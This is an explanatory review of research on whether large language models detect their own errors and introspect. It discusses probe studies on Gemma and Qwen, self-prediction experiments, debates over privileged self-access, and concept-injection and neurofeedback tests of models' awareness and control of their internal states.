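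Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. By the net rate used earlier for mathematics, the model corrected about 15% of its errors, which is within the range of the reasoning models in that study. It accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. About 84% of the answers it rejected were therefore wrong, as were about 18% of those it accepted.

Checking may not explain the whole improvement. The researchers forbade reasoning in the first answer but not in the second, and many second answers included it. Longer answers are also harder to mark. GPT-4o marked both sets, and its marks agreed with a simple text comparison for 93.2% of first answers but only 83.8% of second answers. Some disagreement is natural with longer answers, but the improvement was only 3.7 percentage points, so marking errors could account for part of it.

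The team then trained probes on the activations at the line break after the answer, before the instruction to verify it. Among the wrong answers, the probes predicted which ones the model would reject with an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of .958. The best combination of stated confidence and the probability of the answer's tokens reached .715. Token probability alone was barely better than chance, at .530, which is hard to reconcile with a first-order account.

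Every answer in this comparison was wrong, so the .958 measures how well the probe predicts the model's verdict, not how well it predicts whether an answer is right. This is unsurprising, since activations help produce the verdict. The timing is more interesting, because the verdict was largely fixed before the model reached the instruction to verify.

The probe was much worse at predicting which errors the model could fix. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers and got about a third of them right. The behavioural measures didn't separate the successful changes from the failures (.475, where .5 is chance), and the probe did so only weakly (.614). Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the activations encode whether the model has the knowledge to correct its answer.

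A simpler explanation is that the probe partly detects how difficult the question is, because the model is more likely to get an easy question right on a second attempt. To control for difficulty, the researchers asked each question 20 more times and counted the right answers. The probe still improved predictions of whether the second answer would be right. But this check appears to have included answers that the model left unchanged, since the prediction without the probe already reached .915 instead of .475. So it doesn't show that the probe detects more than difficulty in the 856 cases that matter.

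To test whether the model used the information at the line break, the team reran the verification step on 1,000 questions with the answer blanked out, replacing the starting activations of its tokens with averages. The model could then barely tell right answers from wrong ones, and its d′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the normal activations at the line break, in a single layer about halfway through the network, raised d′ to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the drop. Restoring them at the next token instead had no effect.

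The line break was therefore sufficient for most of the model's error detection, but it wasn't necessary. Ablating it alone had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carried similar information. In a middle layer, ablating that last token lowered d′ to 0.82, and ablating both positions lowered it to 0.31. A researcher who had ablated only the line break might have concluded that it played no part.

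Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model from Alibaba, showed the same pattern. Its probe predicted which errors the model would reject with an area of .917, compared with .646 for the behavioural measures. It also predicted whether changed answers would succeed, with an area of .679 compared with .575. Kumaran's team suspects that reasoning models have learned to use this kind of signal when they abandon a line of reasoning, but didn't test this.

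### Rereading without writing

These results count against the explanation that the model's doubt is just learned phrasing, because the doubt depended on the content of its answer. They don't yet show self-monitoring, in which a model uses information from its own processing that a reader lacks. The researchers gave Gemma its answer back as text in a new prompt, so the model had nothing from the original run except the words of that answer. Anything it detected came from rereading the question and answer, which it did in its activations without writing anything down.

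Kumaran's team compares the process to human memory. Someone who can't recall an actor's name may still recognise that a suggested name is wrong. But people can do this no matter who suggests the name, so this recognition doesn't require special knowledge of one's own thinking.

Gemma could also judge answers it hadn't written. GPT-4o supplied wrong answers to 1,929 of the questions, and Gemma accepted 31% of the plausible ones and 2% of the irrelevant ones, compared with 59% of its own errors on the same questions. Gemma's own errors were by definition answers it had found convincing, so this gap doesn't show that models are lenient towards themselves. A probe trained on Gemma's verdicts about its own answers also predicted its verdicts about GPT-4o's, with an area of .84 for the easier wrong answers, so the signal seems to reflect an evaluation of answers in general.

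The earlier study of stated confidence looked for private information more directly. The activations just before the answer determine its first token, so they should reflect whether the model clearly favoured one answer or nearly chose another. A probe on these activations explained about 20% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with about 75% for a probe at the line break after the answer. Steering, patching and ablation just before the answer did not change the stated confidence. As far as Kumaran and colleagues could tell, Gemma had some private information about how it had chosen its answer but made little use of it in rating its confidence.

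If a model uses private information, it should predict its own errors better than an equally able model can. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to exam questions were right. The two models predicted Qwen's accuracy about equally well, and likewise Llama's. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compared probes trained on a model's own activations with probes trained on those of other models. On factual questions, other models' activations were about as useful as a model's own for two of the three models tested. In mathematics, a model's own activations gave no advantage.

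Both comparisons could still miss private information. Different models tend to get the same questions right, so a probe that predicts one model's correctness will often predict another's. Questions that only one of the two models gets right are the most informative, but a full test set may contain too few of them to show a real advantage.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

Other researchers have asked whether models have any private knowledge of themselves, about errors or anything else. Philosophers call the special way people know their own states "privileged access". For example, you can tell that you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, while other people have to infer it.

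Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested privileged access by asking models to predict their own behaviour. A typical question gave a model the start of a sentence and asked, without allowing written reasoning, what the second character of its continuation would be. Models not trained for this task did about as well as if they had always guessed the most common reply, so the researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They then trained GPT-4o, a more capable model, on the same examples of Llama's behaviour.

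On new sets of prompts, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was also better at predicting itself (49.4%) than Llama was at predicting GPT-4o (36.6%). More training examples didn't close the gap. In another experiment, the team changed GPT-4o's behaviour with additional training that included no questions about itself. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

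These results make it unlikely that the models relied only on facts about themselves in their training data. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model simulates itself, working out what it would write and then picking out the second letter. This would explain why the models couldn't predict features of long outputs, such as the main character's name in a story. On this account, the model has private information only in the sense that it can run the computation that produces its own output.

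The advantage disappeared for the behaviour closest to self-correction, which was changing an answer after a challenge such as "Are you sure?" Llama correctly predicted whether it would change its answer 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o correctly predicted whether Llama would 76.5% of the time. Llama seems to have had no private information about when it would change its answer.

### When another observer could do as well

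Comşa and Shanahan proposed a less demanding, "lightweight" definition of introspection in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025). A model meets it if it describes an internal state accurately and that state helped cause the description. In their example, Google's Gemini wrote a sentence about elephants and then correctly judged whether its temperature setting was high or low.

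Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this counts too much as introspection. If an experimenter takes a feverish man's temperature while he sleeps and shows him the thermometer when he wakes, the man can correctly report that he has a fever. The fever caused his report, but he learned of it as anyone else could. Song and colleagues therefore require introspection to be more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

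They repeated the elephant test with four newer models and asked for either a "factual" or a "crazy" sentence. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. When judging their own temperature, they were no more accurate than other models that saw the same prompt and sentence, and none of the models did better than guessing.

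This shows that the original result could have come from reading the sentence. It is weaker evidence about introspection in general, because temperature is a setting of the sampling program and the model never receives it. A model could detect it only indirectly, for instance from the program repeatedly picking tokens to which the model had given low probability. A model might fail at this and still have access to states in its activations.

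Song's standard also raises a problem for the self-prediction test. An outsider who can run Llama could give it the start of the sentence and read off the second character. This would take little computation and be far more reliable than Llama's 48.5%. Song and colleagues cite the self-prediction results as evidence of privileged access, but their definition, strictly applied, seems to exclude these results unless outsiders are barred from running the model. The two groups also set the outsider different tasks, since Binder's team asks what another model could learn from examples, while Song's team asks what anyone could find out with little computation.

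### Injected concepts

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested whether a model could notice a change to its internal state. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, recorded the model's activations after the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activations after similar requests about other words. The difference served as a representation of "dust". Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a thought, added the representation to its activations, and asked whether it detected anything.

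Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the test, detected and named the injected concept on about 20% of trials at the layer and injection strength that worked best. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models never reported one, so the true rate of false alarms is probably below about 3%. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported the injection before it mentioned the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own strange output. The injections didn't make the model answer "yes" to unrelated questions.

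The model still usually failed. After one injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything, even though the concept had affected the wording of its answer ("The ocean remains calm and undisturbed").

Lindsey requires a model's report to be accurate, to depend on the state it describes, and to draw on internal information about that state instead of the model's own output. The report must also come from an internal representation of the state as a state, such as "a thought about dust", and not just from an urge to write "dust". Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments give only indirect evidence of this last condition. In favour of the injection test, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) relays the argument that the representation of a concept has no direct connection with the idea of having been injected, so a push towards the word "dust" doesn't by itself explain why a model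 answers "yes" when asked whether it detects an injected thought.

### Noticing that something is unusual

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that the injection test requires privileged access, because nothing in the prompt reveals the injection. But they doubt that a "yes" means the model has recognised an injection. In Lindsey's design, "someone changed my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on the same trials, so a model that detected only the second would get the same score as one that detected the first.

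They separated the two by adding trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept but they left its activations unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some detections and very few false alarms, but both also reported injections on many of the new trials. When the researchers added a third option that let the models identify the prompt as the cause, Llama performed close to chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

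This means that success in the original test doesn't prove that a model knows what was done to it. The finding doesn't show that Claude would make the same mistake, since the researchers couldn't inject concepts into Claude. Singh and colleagues also point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large. Such a rule would use private information and often be right, but few people would call it self-awareness.

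*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) measured separately how often models detected an injected concept and how often they identified it. The study injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent replies and named the right concept in 13.9%. Neither model falsely reported an injection in 30 to 50 trials without one. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time.

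The models' wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete, pleasant words, but they should have resembled the injected concept if the models had partial access to the content. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly and then make up its content, and that they name the right concept mainly because the injection keeps pushing them to write about it. Making the model write the concept's name before the question helped it identify the concept more than it helped it detect an anomaly, so detection and identification probably work differently.

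Even detection was less reliable than the absence of false alarms suggests. With an injection at one of the best settings, Qwen reported in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the same setting, it answered "yes" more often when asked about injected thoughts, but some of those detections were probably the same kind of nonsense.

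In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that a model detects an injected concept even when its answer doesn't show it. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first turn of a conversation and ended the injection before asking the model about it. Because the text of the first turn was fixed in advance and the injection had ended, the model couldn't infer the injection from strange output or a continuing disturbance. It could detect the injection only from what remained of its activations from that turn.

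The injection raised the average probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3% with a plain question. After the model read a document explaining how it might have access to its earlier states, the probability was 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without one. The tendency to answer "yes" was much stronger in the middle and later layers, but the last few layers suppressed it. A model's denial is therefore poor evidence that its activations contain no signal.

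The study also found more information about content than Lederman and Mahowald did. When the model chose from a list of nine concepts, it nearly always recognised "programming" and usually recognised "death" and "truth", but it never picked "cats" or "bread". This rules out random noise but not a simple bias, because an earlier injection of "programming" might make the model more likely to pick that item whether or not it recognises it as injected.

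The probability of "yes" also rose on questions unrelated to injections, by up to 25.8 percentage points on ones that often confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The explanatory document helped two Qwen models but cut the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75.2% to 37.9%. A general increase in uncertainty may explain part of the results, and a single prompt isn't enough to establish what a model can detect.

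### Controlling a hidden state

Metacognition includes control as well as monitoring, so a model with access to its own states might also be able to change them. In neurofeedback, people learn to change their brain activity by watching a display of it. Ji-An and colleagues adapted the method to language models. They showed sentences to a model with labels calculated from its own activations, then asked it to predict the labels of new sentences or to write a sentence that would receive a particular label.

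The models had some success at predicting the labels, but they may not have needed access to their activations to do so. The labels often corresponded to the meaning of the sentences, such as whether they described something morally wrong. Singh and colleagues found that probes with access only to the input predicted some of the labels at least as well as the models did. When the researchers constructed labels unrelated to meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would have achieved by always guessing the more common label.

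*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) removed the clues from the text. A model had to repeat the same sentence 50 times and received a score after each repetition. A probe calculated the score from the model's activations, for example from how positive they made the sentence seem, but the prompt didn't reveal this. To raise the score, the model would have had to change its activations without changing its words.

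None of the four models could do this reliably. For sentiment, the probe's reading drifted upwards whether the score rewarded positive activations, rewarded negative ones or was random. Some other settings showed significant effects, but they were small and inconsistent.

The experiment shows that the earlier success doesn't prove private control. Models may still have such control, though, and fail because they can't work out what the score rewards. Lindsey avoided that difficulty by telling models which word to think about while they copied out an unrelated sentence. The models' activations represented the word more strongly than when they were told not to think about it. But because the instruction named the word, the models didn't have to discover anything about their own activations.

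### Knowing a state and noticing an error

A model can report its own state accurately without detecting that its answer is wrong. If it would name Sydney as the capital of Australia, it can correctly predict that its answer will begin with S and earn full marks on a self-prediction test. Conversely, Gemma rejected wrong answers in the trivia experiment without describing any internal state. To detect an error, a model has to compare its answer with something else, such as the facts, the rules of arithmetic or what it had been about to write.

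Another of Lindsey's experiments makes the last kind of comparison. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called it an accident. When Lindsey repeated the test but also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations just before the inserted word, the model accepted the word as intentional. The visible text was the same both times, so the model's answer must have depended on its earlier activations, which a reader of the conversation can't see.

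This is better evidence of self-monitoring than the trivia experiment provides, although the effect was unreliable and was weaker in most of the other models. But the model was checking whether it had intended the word, not whether the word was right. This check could catch an error where the sampling program picked 406 even though the model had given 408 a higher probability, but it couldn't catch a 406 that the model had intended to write.

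The same method could separate self-monitoring from rereading in arithmetic. Researchers could insert a wrong digit into a model's calculation and count how often the model flags the error. They could then repeat the test while injecting the activations that normally occur just before the model writes that digit. A model that only rereads its work should flag the error equally often in both conditions, because the written calculation is the same. If the model flagged the error less often with the injection, and injections for unrelated digits didn't have the same effect, it would be relying at least partly on an internal record of what it was about to write.
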